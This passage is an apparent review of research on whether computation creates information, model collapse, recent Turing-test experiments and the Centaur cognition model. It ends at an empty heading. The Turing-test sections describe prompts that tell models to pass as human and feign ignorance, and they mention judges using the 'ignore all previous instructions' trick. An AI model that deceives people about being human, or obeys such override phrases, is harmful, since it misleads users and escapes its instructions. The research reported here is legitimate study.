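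A further experiment with rule 54 compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that produced the intermediate rows first. With little computing power, the direct models did better, and their epiplexity rose as they trained with more. Above a certain level of computing power, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, and the epiplexity fell sharply, probably because they had learned the short rule itself. The weaker observer therefore needed more knowledge, because it lacked the computing power to simulate the moving patterns and had to learn how they behave.

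Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that challenges the view that a model trained to match its data can learn only what was in the process that produced the data. If a murder mystery names the criminal near the end, a model that reliably predicts the name must have worked it out from the clues. The author may have chosen the murderer first and planted the clues afterwards, without ever working out the name from them.

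They tested the idea on sequences of eight symbols. A random table gave the probability of each symbol following each of the others, and a short program used the table to produce a sequence. The model received the table with part of it hidden, and then the sequence. It learned to use the visible part and to estimate the hidden part from the symbols so far. The program never estimates anything, so the model had learned a method that the program did not use. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when all of it or none of it was.

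### How much of this is proved

The proofs cover less than the experiments suggest. The theorem in which computation greatly increases information is about the time-bounded entropy of a pseudorandom generator's output. Finzi and colleagues also prove that this output has almost no epiplexity, so the added information is noise rather than what people mean when they say that AlphaZero learned something.

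For structure, they prove only that there are sources whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the length of the data. The logarithm grows very slowly, rising in base 2 from about 20 to about 30 as the data grow from a million bits to a billion. The proof also gives no example of such a source. Like the results about generators, it assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes seems to be one, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Cryptographers rely on such functions, but nobody has proved that they exist.

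The evidence for large amounts of structure therefore comes from trained networks, and the estimates are rough. One method adds up the gap between a model's current error and its final error throughout training. It typically gives a figure several times larger than a more rigorous method, although the two usually rank datasets in a similar order.

High epiplexity also does not mean that what a model learned is useful. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on records of chess games that gave the moves and then the final board, and others on the same records with the board first. The second order is harder because the model has to work out how the game could have reached that position. It also produced higher epiplexity. After further training, the models that had seen the board first were much better at judging who was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles. The researchers stress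 that their measure counts structure regardless of what it is about.

Even so, their main criticism of the input-bound claim doesn't depend on the new measures being perfect. The two theorems leave out the amount of computation needed to reach a result, which often determines whether a real observer knows it.

### The ceiling and the search below it

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, also think that limits on computing matter, but they deny that computation creates information. In their view, the data limit how much anyone can learn from them, and computation only makes more of that learnable information accessible.

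The paper illustrates this with a row of positions that contains a single 1. If there are eight positions, the row carries 3 bits of information about where the 1 is. Someone who can inspect only four positions finds the 1 half the time, gaining 3 bits, and otherwise narrows it down to the remaining four, gaining 1 bit. The average gain is 2 bits. Inspecting more positions in the same row raises the average to a maximum of 3 bits.

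This disagreement is partly about words. Finzi and colleagues do not claim to refute the data-processing inequality, and Zenil and colleagues do not think it determines which learning method works best. The million pseudorandom bits are new to any fast observer, as Finzi and colleagues would emphasise, but they carry no information about the world beyond what was in the seed, which is the point Zenil and colleagues want to defend.

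An experiment by Zenil and colleagues supports the idea that computation gives access to what is already in the data. They took 48 bit sequences produced by simple rules and tested how well several methods could predict the next 64 bits of each from the first 16. A small neural network trained on those 16 bits got 54% right, little better than guessing. A method that averaged the predictions of every candidate rule consistent with the 16 bits got 75%, and its accuracy rose as the researchers allowed longer rules. However, the comparison favours the averaging method, because the researchers also gave it, as an input, a list of candidates that included the right answer.

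An ideal version of this search is called Solomonoff induction. It predicts by a weighted vote among all the programs that fit the evidence so far, and each extra bit of length halves a program's vote. No computer can carry it out in full, but some researchers think language models approximate it. Zenil and colleagues tested 26 model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), with 0.8 billion to 35 billion adjustable numbers, on sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They compared the models with the weighted vote of 177,591 programs that produce such sequences, a class small enough for the vote to be calculated exactly.

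They compared each model with a very simple code that predicts the next digit from how often each digit has occurred. A weighted vote that gives this code a tenth of the weight always assigns a sequence at least a tenth of the probability that the code does, so it can never fall more than log₂10, or about 3.3, bits behind. After 24 digits, on its worst sequence, the best checkpoint was 4.5 bits behind the code, the median checkpoint 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 digits, the three best checkpoints levelled off between 7 and 13 bits behind, while three others kept falling further behind.

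This is good evidence that these models do not predict as that particular weighted vote would. But the figure of a tenth is a choice, and a vote that gave the code less weight could fall further behind. Some related measurements changed when the researchers put a space after each digit. The test also did not examine the paper's other subject, whether any model can improve itself. Zenil and colleagues exempt some recent systems, naming Fable and Astra, which they no longer regard as purely statistical language models.

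### Models that learn from their own output

Their argument about self-improvement is separate from the test, and simpler. Suppose a successor R learns only to predict the output of an existing model Q. Its average error is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is the entropy of Q's output, which R cannot change, and D(Q‖R) measures how far R's probabilities are from Q's. D is never negative and is zero only when the two models are the same, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

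For example, if a model chooses between two answers and is right 70% of the time, a successor that matches it perfectly will also be right 70% of the time. The successor could do better by always choosing the model's more common answer, much as the chess imitators did at low temperature. But if the model had been right only 30% of the time, the same change would make the successor wrong every time. The model's answers alone do not show which case applies, so that information has to come from another source.

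Zenil and colleagues ran three versions of a program that tried to find the rule behind a sequence. Each began with eight true bits and added evidence in 14 rounds.

| Source of the added bits | Accuracy on 64 further bits | Found the exact rule |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own current best rule | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true value at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| The true value where the program was least certain | 100% | 100% |

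All three versions agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so agreement did not show which was improving. The size of the difference is unsurprising, though, because the second and third versions received parts of the right answer.

An outside check can help a system improve without adding new facts. AlphaZero's win signal came from the rules of chess, which were part of its program from the start. By the theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, the signal therefore added almost no information, but the network could not have improved without it. The check worked because the rules stayed fixed while the network's play changed. A proof checker provides the same kind of fixed check for a model that writes proofs. Such a check is harder to find for open-ended research, where a system may also have to decide what counts as success.

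Without a check, repeated training on a model's own output can reduce its quality or variety, a loss researchers call *model collapse*. Suppose that 1% of a model's texts mention a rare disease, and that its successor learns from only 100 of them. The chance that none of the 100 mentions the disease is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, the successor never mentions it, and neither does any later model in the line. In the simple case that Zenil and colleagues analyse, training on a sample of N texts removes, on average, 1/N of the remaining variety in each generation, so larger samples slow the loss but do not stop it. With 100 texts, less than 1% of the variety would be left after 500 generations.

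The result is different if people keep the original data. If each generation takes a tenth of its training data from the originals, and the samples are large enough for chance not to matter, the difference between the model and the originals shrinks by a tenth each time. After 20 generations, 12% of it is left. The difference still disappears if the share of original data falls towards zero slowly enough. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually remove all of it, but shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on leave half.

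The data-processing inequality explains why keeping the originals helps. When each model in a series is trained only on the previous one's output, information about the original texts can be lost at any step, and no later step can restore it. As Noël puts it, "you cannot know what has been forgotten before you heard about it". A model also trained on the originals has another source, so a disease missing from its predecessor's output can reappear. Model collapse is therefore a danger of replacing old data with a model's output, and does not show that synthetic data are useless.

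### Missing facts and unknown consequences

The theorems do show that a program cannot learn facts about the world that none of its inputs carry. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) gives examples from physics. A particle detector has gaps in its coverage and limited resolution, and a larger model cannot recover what the detector never recorded. In cosmology, different combinations of physical quantities can produce almost identical observations, so no analysis of those observations alone can identify the right combination.

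Grosso and colleagues apply the same reasoning to data augmentation, in which researchers make extra training examples by altering the ones they have. Rotating pictures of galaxies helps a network learn that a galaxy's orientation doesn't matter, but physicists already knew this, and the rotated pictures contain no new evidence about galaxies. All these limits apply to people too, since a physicist with the same recordings cannot recover the missing data either.

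Mathematics is different because the data-processing inequality is about uncertain facts, such as how a coin landed, and the 10,000th prime was never uncertain in this sense. Its Shannon entropy is zero, so I(X;W) and I(Y;W) are both zero, and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0 whether a program prints the prime, 104,729, or prints nothing. The limit on Kolmogorov complexity doesn't prevent programs from solving open problems either. A short program could go through all possible proofs in order of length and would eventually find a proof if one existed, though this could take longer than the age of the universe.

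A program therefore cannot supply facts that are missing from its inputs, but it can derive consequences of those inputs that nobody has worked out. It is not always easy to tell whether an answer is missing from the inputs or just hasn't been worked out. A long message encrypted with a 128-bit key usually contains enough information to determine what it says, but no known fast method can read it, so failing to extract something from data does not show that it isn't there.

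Many scientific discoveries require both searching existing data and doing new experiments. The DNA repeats next to the enzyme's gene were already in the databases, so finding them took only a search. But existing sequences and measurements may not be enough to work out what the enzyme system does inside a cell, in which case someone will have to do the experiment.

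## Turing tests with language models, 2024 to 2026

Several experiments have tested whether people can tell a language model from a person, and their results seem to conflict. Judges took the machine for the human in 73% of games in one experiment and in 1 of 37 games in another.

Many early experiments used a two-player game in which a judge talks to one partner and says whether it is a person or a machine. In five-minute games, Cameron Jones, Benjamin Bergen and others found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and its successor GPT-4o 77% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how readily the judges called any partner human.

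Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) describes an experiment at Université Paris Cité in which the judges were seven language models from about mid-2025. They could ask a hidden partner up to ten questions. They correctly identified people in 123 of 140 tests, but machines in only 3 of 98. Overall they were right in 126 of 238 tests, or 53%, presumably because they said "human" nearly every time.

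In Turing's three-party game, a tendency to think everyone sounds human does not help the judge. The judge can also compare the person and the machine directly.

### Jones and Bergen's three-party games

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; preprint 2025) reports the largest three-party experiment. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge typed to the human witness and the AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. A system's win rate is the share of its rounds in which the judge chose it.

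GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 each took the test with two prompts (instructions given before the conversation starts). The short prompt included a statement that the model was about to take part in a Turing test, an instruction to convince the judge that it was human, some recent news and details of the study. The persona prompt added an instruction to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. GPT-4o received only the short prompt. Weizenbaum's program ELIZA served as a check that the judges were paying attention.

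| Machine | Wins with student judges | Wins with Prolific judges | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 74 of 107 | 111 of 147 | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1, persona | 49 of 108 | 90 of 139 | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1, short prompt | 14 of 53 | 33 of 70 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 18 of 65 | 32 of 76 | 36% |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 | 20 of 73 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 9 of 54 | 18 of 71 | 22% |

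The table covers 1,023 games. When the choice was between a human and ELIZA, judges correctly picked the human about three times in four, so they were not simply guessing. Some of those who chose ELIZA did so because it did not behave as they expected an AI to, including one who wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

Because each judge had only five minutes to divide between two conversations, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each, with 205 new participants from Prolific. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMA-3.1 won 84 of 151 (56%), and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%). The conversations contained nearly three times as many messages as before, but the judges still could not reliably tell either language model from a human.

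### What a win rate of 73% means

Judges who could find no difference between the witnesses would have to guess, so a perfect imitation would be judged human in half its games. GPT-4.5 was judged human in 73%. Someone who knew this in advance could have identified the model in 185 of 254 games by reversing every verdict. The judges were therefore responding to a real difference between the model and the people, but they usually mistook which was which. GPT-4.5 failed the strict standard of indistinguishability, and its score was almost as far above 50% as ELIZA's was below it.

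Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem. A friendly, quick-witted person might beat most other people at this game, and nobody would conclude that they were a machine. They suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

This is a good reply to the argument that a score above 50% shows the machine can be told apart from humans, but it does not establish that the machine is indistinguishable from them. Two people drawn at random from the same group would each win half the time on average, so a program that reproduced the behaviour of the whole group would also win half the time. GPT-4.5 played one kind of person in every game, and that kind happened to match what judges expected of a human better than the real humans did.

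A machine that scores exactly 50% in the three-party game is indistinguishable from a person, as Jones and Bergen write, but only on average. If half the judges always spotted the machine and the other half always took it for the human, it would win half its games even though no judge was guessing. LLaMA-3.1 showed a smaller split between groups of judges, winning 45% of its games with students and 65% with Prolific judges. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is not visible in the overall figure of 56%.

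The experiment shows that ordinary people, given five or fifteen minutes and no training, could not reliably identify the person when the other witness was one of these models with this persona. This matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a stranger online.

### Turing's rules without a clock

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, argue that none of the earlier experiments followed Turing's instructions. They treat the five minutes of questioning he mentioned as part of his forecast, not as a rule of the test. Following Copeland, they compare the machine's score with the score of a man posing as a woman, not with 50%.

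Both games took place in person at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with no time limit. In the computer game, the interrogator sat in one room with two laptops, one connected to a person in another room and the other to GPT-4-Turbo. After asking questions, the interrogator labelled one laptop "COMPUTER" and the other "HUMAN". Students and staff in computer science and philosophy could not take part in this game, because Turing wanted non-expert judges. After some exclusions, there were 37 games of each type, with 185 participants who each played once.

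Interrogators correctly identified the machine, GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37 games. In the games with a man and a woman, they correctly identified the two in 16 of 37, so the men fooled them 57% of the time. This is a first estimate of a figure that Turing left open, but with so few games the true figure could be from about 41% to 72%. On Copeland's reading, GPT-4-Turbo would have had to win about 21 games, rather than one, to match the men.

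Half of the games against the machine ended within about 12 minutes, while the man–woman games typically took twice as long. Only four games ended within five minutes, and the interrogator was right in all four. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why earlier experiments favoured the machine.

The older model and its prompt explain the result better than the lack of a time limit. GPT-4o, a later model from the same family, won 22% of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games when it had no persona. In 2025, Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría tested ChatGPT-4 in ten three-party games of seven minutes each, and judges identified it in nine. So judges could usually identify models of this generation in the three-party game even when they had little time.

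The time limit may still have had some effect. The best evidence comes from LLaMA-3.1, because it played with the same persona and the same kind of judges under both of Jones and Bergen's time limits. Among Prolific judges, its win rate fell from 65% in games of up to five minutes to 56% in games of up to fifteen. This drop of 9 percentage points could be due to chance, and the figures are compatible with anything from a drop of about 20 points to a slight rise. Even a 20-point drop would leave LLaMA-3.1 far above GPT-4-Turbo's 3%. Temtsin and colleagues found no sign within their own experiment that longer games made interrogators more accurate, but this is weak evidence because the interrogators decided when to stop, and those who spotted the machine early had no reason to continue.

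The model's effect is harder to separate from the prompt's. GPT-4o did badly with the short prompt in three-party games, but judges took it for a person 77% of the time when it had a persona in two-party games. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to write formally, in no more than two sentences, and to make frequent grammatical mistakes, which is an odd combination for a student chatting to a stranger. They also told it to pause before answering, which a language model cannot do unless the software running it delays the answer. GPT-4-Turbo might have won several more games with a better prompt.

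Temtsin and colleagues think that their result may extend to other language models because progress has become incremental. This is not convincing, because GPT-5 had already won 59% of its fifteen-minute games by August 2026, when they revised the paper. Their method is more valuable than their conclusion about a model that OpenAI had replaced several times, but nobody has yet tried it on a recent model.

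### A test in Finnish

Most of the successes came from games in English, the language with the most text for models to learn from. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, preregistered a prediction that a model would do worse in Finnish, which has far fewer speakers and a spoken form quite different from the written one.

Thirty-six people completed the game online in May 2026, each acting as a judge while also answering another judge's questions. A judge typed a question and saw two answers side by side, one from a person and one from ChatGPT 5.2. After each pair of answers, the judge said which was human, how sure they were and why. Judges had to ask at least three questions before giving a final verdict. The games took 30 to 100 minutes.

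Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong, and 3 counted as undecided because the judge was not at all confident. The judges also gave 178 verdicts on single questions, of which 66 were correct, 70 were wrong, and 42 were undecided. The prediction was wrong, and the model met Segersven and Henttonen's criterion for passing.

The judges' reasons are more informative than the totals. The table groups the 178 verdicts by what the judge relied on, and its last column comes from the accuracy ratios in the paper.

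| What the judge went by | Verdicts | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes | 73 | +10 |
| Style of language | 58 | −20 |
| Known strengths and weaknesses of language models | 24 | +7 |
| Signs of having a body and being in a place | 14 | 0 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −1 |

Judges were wrong much more often than right when they relied on style, and these errors cancelled out their modest ability to tell the model from the person by other means. In 23 cases, judges said explicitly that colloquial Finnish was a sign of a human. They were right in 2 of these, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. One judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves, and chose the answer with a missing comma and a casual verb form as the human's. The model had written that answer. The person's reply, which recommended buying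 Bitcoin at eighteen, was in tidier Finnish.

In earlier imitation games between people, style was the most reliable clue, because an outsider who pretends to belong to a group usually gets its way of talking slightly wrong. Language models learn style from enormous amounts of text and have little trouble with it, so a judge who relies on style will do worse than chance.

There are reasons for caution about the table. The two researchers initially disagreed about how to classify 69 of the 178 verdicts and settled these by discussion. Judges may also have turned to style mainly because the answers gave them nothing else to go on, so their reliance on it may reflect weak questions as much as the usefulness of style as a clue. The software also gave the model the approximate length of the human's answer so that it could match it. This removed an uninteresting clue that might have given the model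 away, but it also gave the model help that an impostor would not normally have.

### How many games a test needs

Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as having passed if the judges' final accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. This common rule makes it easier for a machine to pass when the experiment is smaller. Suppose there are only five games and the judge is right in all five. Someone tossing a coin would get all five right or all five wrong with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. This is above the usual 5% threshold for significance, so the machine would pass by a standard two-sided test even though the judge was right every time.

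For a result near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 98/√n percentage points, where n is the number of games. In the Finnish experiment, judges were right in 17 of 33 decided verdicts, or 52%. The margin is about 17 points, so their true accuracy could be anywhere between about 34% and 69%. If judges could identify the person 60% of the time, an experiment of this size would have only about a one in six chance of detecting that they did better than guessing. Raising that chance to four in five would take about 200 games.

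It would be better to decide beforehand how small a difference is too small to matter. If the answer is five points, a machine should pass only when the whole interval lies between 45% and 55%. That takes about 400 games even if the result is almost exactly 50%, and more if it is not. None of these experiments meets that standard. LLaMA-3.1's 56% in fifteen-minute games, for example, comes with an interval from about 48% to 64%. (These calculations treat the games as independent. Jones and Bergen's participants judged several games each, so their real margins are probably a little wider.)

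A small experiment can show that a machine clearly fails the test, but showing that it passes takes much more evidence. Temtsin and colleagues had only 37 verdicts, but because 36 were correct, they could put the interrogators' accuracy at 88% or more.

If judges do no better than chance, the machine may be very good or the judges may be careless. Jones and Bergen's experiments included ELIZA as a control, and its low scores make careless judging an unlikely explanation for their results. The Finnish experiment had no such control, but its judges did better than chance when they looked for signs of a personal self, which suggests that at least some of them were trying.

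### Who wrote the prompt

Prompting GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona raised its win rate from 36% to 73%. Someone who believes programs are bounded by their inputs could argue that the researchers passed the test, since the model only followed their script.

Jones and Bergen answer, correctly, that every AI system needs some instructions, and that further training could build the same behaviour into a model without a prompt. The prompt also contained none of the replies. It described a character, and GPT-4.5 had to work out what that character would say to a stranger who asked about lunch, whereas the writers of Block's imaginary table would have thought of every joke in it.

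But the prompt did supply something the models had not used on their own. The short prompt told them that they were in a Turing test and had to seem human, yet they still did not convince most judges. Jones and Bergen conclude that even very capable models could not easily infer what would look human. The researchers had also tried five prompts on seven models in a pilot study and kept the best. This did not inflate the 73%, which comes from new games, but the figure reflects the researchers' work as well as the model's ability.

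Segersven and Henttonen reduced the human contribution by asking the model to write its own prompt. They described the experiment in three sentences and asked for instructions that would make a language model a credible imitator. The model wrote instructions to be a Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes casually, forgets details, sometimes dodges a question and avoids lists and balanced arguments, and to aim to seem ordinary rather than intelligent or helpful. By 2026, then, a model could write useful advice on passing for a person when asked. The experiment does not show how much the advice helped, because the researchers ran no games without it.

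### Feigned ignorance

Several of these prompts instructed the model to hide its knowledge. In Jones and Bergen's earlier two-party games, the prompt described a character who was "not very knowledgeable about stuff" and "pretty bad at math". Temtsin and colleagues compare this with Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy in a well-known 2014 test so that judges would forgive its mistakes.

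Goostman's youth and foreignness hid things the program could not do, whereas a modern language model can answer far more questions than the average person and would give itself away by answering them. In Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators' verdicts were among the most accurate when their reason was that the human witness had not known something. Turing foresaw the problem when he had his imaginary machine get a sum wrong.

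To feign ignorance well, a model has to know roughly what an ordinary person knows, which is an ability in itself. But because models need to feign ignorance to do well, the game no longer measures what Turing hoped it would. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of Jones and Bergen's games, while in 61% they made small talk about the witnesses' day or work. Mathematical ability, for example, is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing well in such games. Jones and Bergen accept that their experiment tests whether a machine seems human and does not directly test intelligence.

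### The choice of judges

Student judges were right in 61% of their games and Prolific judges in 47%, and the students did better against every machine. The students could ask about campus slang or places to eat, and Jones and Bergen suggest that this common ground helped them. The human witnesses in the student games were also young, like the model's persona, whereas the average Prolific participant was 39 and may have sounded less like the judge's idea of someone chatting online.

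Neither knowing more about language models nor using chatbots often consistently helped judges tell the model from a person. The judges who did best typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a standard trick like telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges did this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Questions about human experience were among the least useful. People have written a great deal about being in love, for example, so a model has plenty of text to draw on.

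The result was different when the judges shared a more specialised experience. In 2025 Segersven and Ilkka Arminen ran a Turing test among rock climbers. As Segersven and Henttonen summarise it, the model handled climbing slang and facts fluently but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This is close to French's prediction that a machine that had not lived a human life would eventually reveal it. It also suggests that the general questions failed because anyone can write a passable sentence about the wind on their face, while it takes a climber to know which remarks about fear sound like those of someone who has been frightened on a rock.

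Nobody has yet given experienced judges an hour or more with a recent model, a strong persona and money at stake. Nor has anyone run a large conversational trial of French's questions, which ask for ratings of invented words. The closest study is *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), whose six tasks are word association, conversation, describing pictures and three tests of vision. It compares 636 people with 37 AI systems in 72,191 short tests, with 1,916 human judges. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues report that the gap is narrowing, but not that it has closed.

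### Imitating one particular person

In all of these games the machine could choose what kind of person to be. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) removed that freedom in *Who are you?* with their Personal Imitation Game. The judge knows the target and has to say which of two players is the target and which is an impersonator.

They first tried it with ten groups of three people who knew each other well. The players discussed a set topic for up to ten minutes, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could not ask unrelated personal questions. Judges identified the target in 17 of 30 rounds, a result that chance could explain. Judges who were right were more confident on average than those who were wrong, but those who were wrong still reported about 72% confidence.

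The lead author then built a machine to impersonate him. It ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and could search 434,085 messages from eleven years of his conversations, about 39% of which he had written. It also had the results of a personality test, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word account of his life. Friends and colleagues acted as judges. In 7 of 10 rounds they chose the machine over a friend who was imitating him, and in 13 of 20 they chose the real man over the machine.

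Neither result differs significantly from chance, and Wellyanto and colleagues do not claim otherwise. In their games against the real man, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The ban on personal questions also made the machine harder to detect, because a friend's best question is usually about something they did together. Wellyanto and colleagues cite the Individual Turing Test, an experiment in which machines that imitated a particular person did much better with strangers than with people who knew that person.

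## Models of human thought and whether they work as people do, 2024 to 2026

One way to measure how well a machine copies a person is to see whether it can fool the person's friends for ten minutes. Another is to ask both the same questions and count how often their answers agree. Researchers have made this comparison with individuals and with whole psychology experiments. Some have also looked inside language models and animal brains to find out how they produce their behavior.

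### Simulations of real people from interviews

Joon Sung Park and colleagues, in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), simulated 1,052 people in the United States. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life and opinions. A language model then read the transcript and answered questions as that person. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports the main result: the simulations reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

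The 85% figure is the simulations' accuracy divided by people's own consistency. In the first version of the paper, the simulations matched about 69% of a person's answers, people matched about 81% of their own when asked again two weeks later, and 69 divided by 81 is 0.85. The adjustment is reasonable because no model could be expected to predict an answer that the person will change within two weeks. Simulations given only a person's age, sex, race and political views scored 71% on the same scale, so the interview helped, but those few facts were enough to get most of the score.

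A score of 100% would not make a simulation a perfect copy either. Suppose someone answers "agree" to a question 80% of the time and "disagree" the rest. The probability that they give the same answer twice is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A model that always answers "agree" matches them 80% of the time, so it scores 80/68, or 118%. But because the model never changes its answer, a judge who could repeat the question often enough could tell it from the person.

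The study did not test conversation, the weakest of the four standards of indistinguishability. Even on the survey, the simulations matched the participants' answers less closely than the participants themselves did when they took it again.

### How Centaur predicts choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) set out to build a single model that could predict what people do in any psychology experiment that can be described in words. They collected 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people had made 10,681,650 choices, and wrote out each person's session as ordinary text. In a typical experiment, a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out, and the text records each choice and what it won.

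The researchers built Centaur from Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers. They left those numbers unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the total, which they trained only to predict what people chose. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

To test it, they held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment. A model that gave probability p to the choice a person made scored ln(1/p) for that choice, so a lower average is better. Guessing evenly between two options scores 0.69, and giving the person's choice a probability of about 64% scores 0.44.

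| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

In the second test, magic carpets replaced the spaceships of the version in the training data. The training data for the third included experiments with two slot machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three. It contained no logical reasoning problems at all. (Scores in different rows are not comparable, because the tasks allow different numbers of answers.)

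Centaur also did better than the specialised model in all but one of the experiments that had one. These models are short, explicit theories, such as that people raise their estimate of a slot machine after a win and lower it after a loss. The comparison put them at some disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each participant separately, as *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out, but here one set of parameters was used for everyone. In the test with three slot machines, the specialised model used parameters fitted to an experiment with two.

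### Predicting choices without the task

Centaur is given everything a participant has done so far, and people's choices tend to follow regular patterns from one to the next. Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models comes from these patterns. They found that it beat those models even when the text described no task, and that without the earlier choices it did worse than them in other tasks.

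A simple case shows how this is possible. If people repeat their last choice 80% of the time, a model that knows only this scores

0.8 × ln(1/0.8) + 0.2 × ln(1/0.2) = 0.50.

That is better than the specialised models' average of 0.56, although the model has no information about whether the person is choosing slot machines or planting trees.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar check on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. In one version they removed the instructions, in another they removed everything except the choices, and in a third they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J, whatever else the text contained. Centaur beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two when only the choices were left.

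Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions. The false instructions are weak evidence for this. Centaur's task is to predict what the participant does next, and the record showed participants who did not always press J. Anyone reading that record would conclude that the participant was ignoring the instruction, and would predict accordingly. The version with only the choices is more damaging, because it shows that a model can beat the specialised theories without any information about what people were deciding. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly warns that hidden regularities in the training data may explain some of Centaur's success.

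Centaur made some use of the instructions, since it scored best on every task when they were intact. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute made this point in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, but thought Liu and Ding had done enough to shift the burden of proof. Live Science asked Binz and colleagues about Liu and Ding's findings, but they had not replied by publication.

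### Letting Centaur play alone

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person from start to finish. Suppose a player choosing between two slot machines switches once in 100 rounds. A rule that always predicts the previous choice will be right 98 times out of 99, but if the rule is used to generate the choices, it will never produce a switch.

Namazova and colleagues therefore let Centaur play alone, feeding its own choices back to it. In one game, the first machine paid out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and after 50 rounds they changed places. Centaur had predicted another player's choices in this game better than Llama did, but it adapted to the change less well than Llama when it played for itself, and in some runs it never adapted. (The other player was a simple learning program, not a person.)

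In a second game, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they have longer to use what they find out. Centaur did not show this effect when it played. But Binz and colleagues had found that in their simulations of the same game, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average, against 52.8 for people, and was about as willing to try the less familiar machine. Both findings could be right, since a player can score as well as people do without adjusting to the number of choices left. This also makes an average score a poor guide to whether Centaur explores for the reasons people do.

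The third game was a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data. Players must discover an unstated rule, such as sorting by colour, and notice when it changes. The specialised model predicted people better than Centaur did. Centaur was also much more likely than people to keep using an old rule or to abandon a correct one.

### Memory and reaction times

Several critics tested whether Centaur has human limits. Kritik Bakış's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a reprint of a news story from *Science*, describes tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues. People can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, but Centaur could recall up to 256. The researchers could also prompt it to respond in one millisecond, too fast for a signal to travel from a person's eye to their hand.

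The memory result arises because a language model has the whole text available, so repeating a long list is more like copying than remembering. The difference is large enough to rule out strong equivalence (going through the same steps as a person), which is a serious problem for the claim that Centaur remembers as people do.

People take longer over choices when they are torn between the options. Binz and colleagues had used Centaur's uncertainty about each choice to predict how long people took, in nearly four million cases. Its uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in their statistical model, compared with 77% for the specialised models. This is good evidence that Centaur is uncertain where people are. But a separate formula turned the uncertainty into a time, so the result does not show that anything inside Centaur takes longer.

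*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) reports that the way a task is carried out reliably distinguishes people from current AI agents, even when both perform equally well. Centaur therefore does not meet the third standard. It also does not meet the second standard, which covers all of a person's behaviour, because it can take part only in experiments that can be written as text.

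### Whether good predictions explain anything

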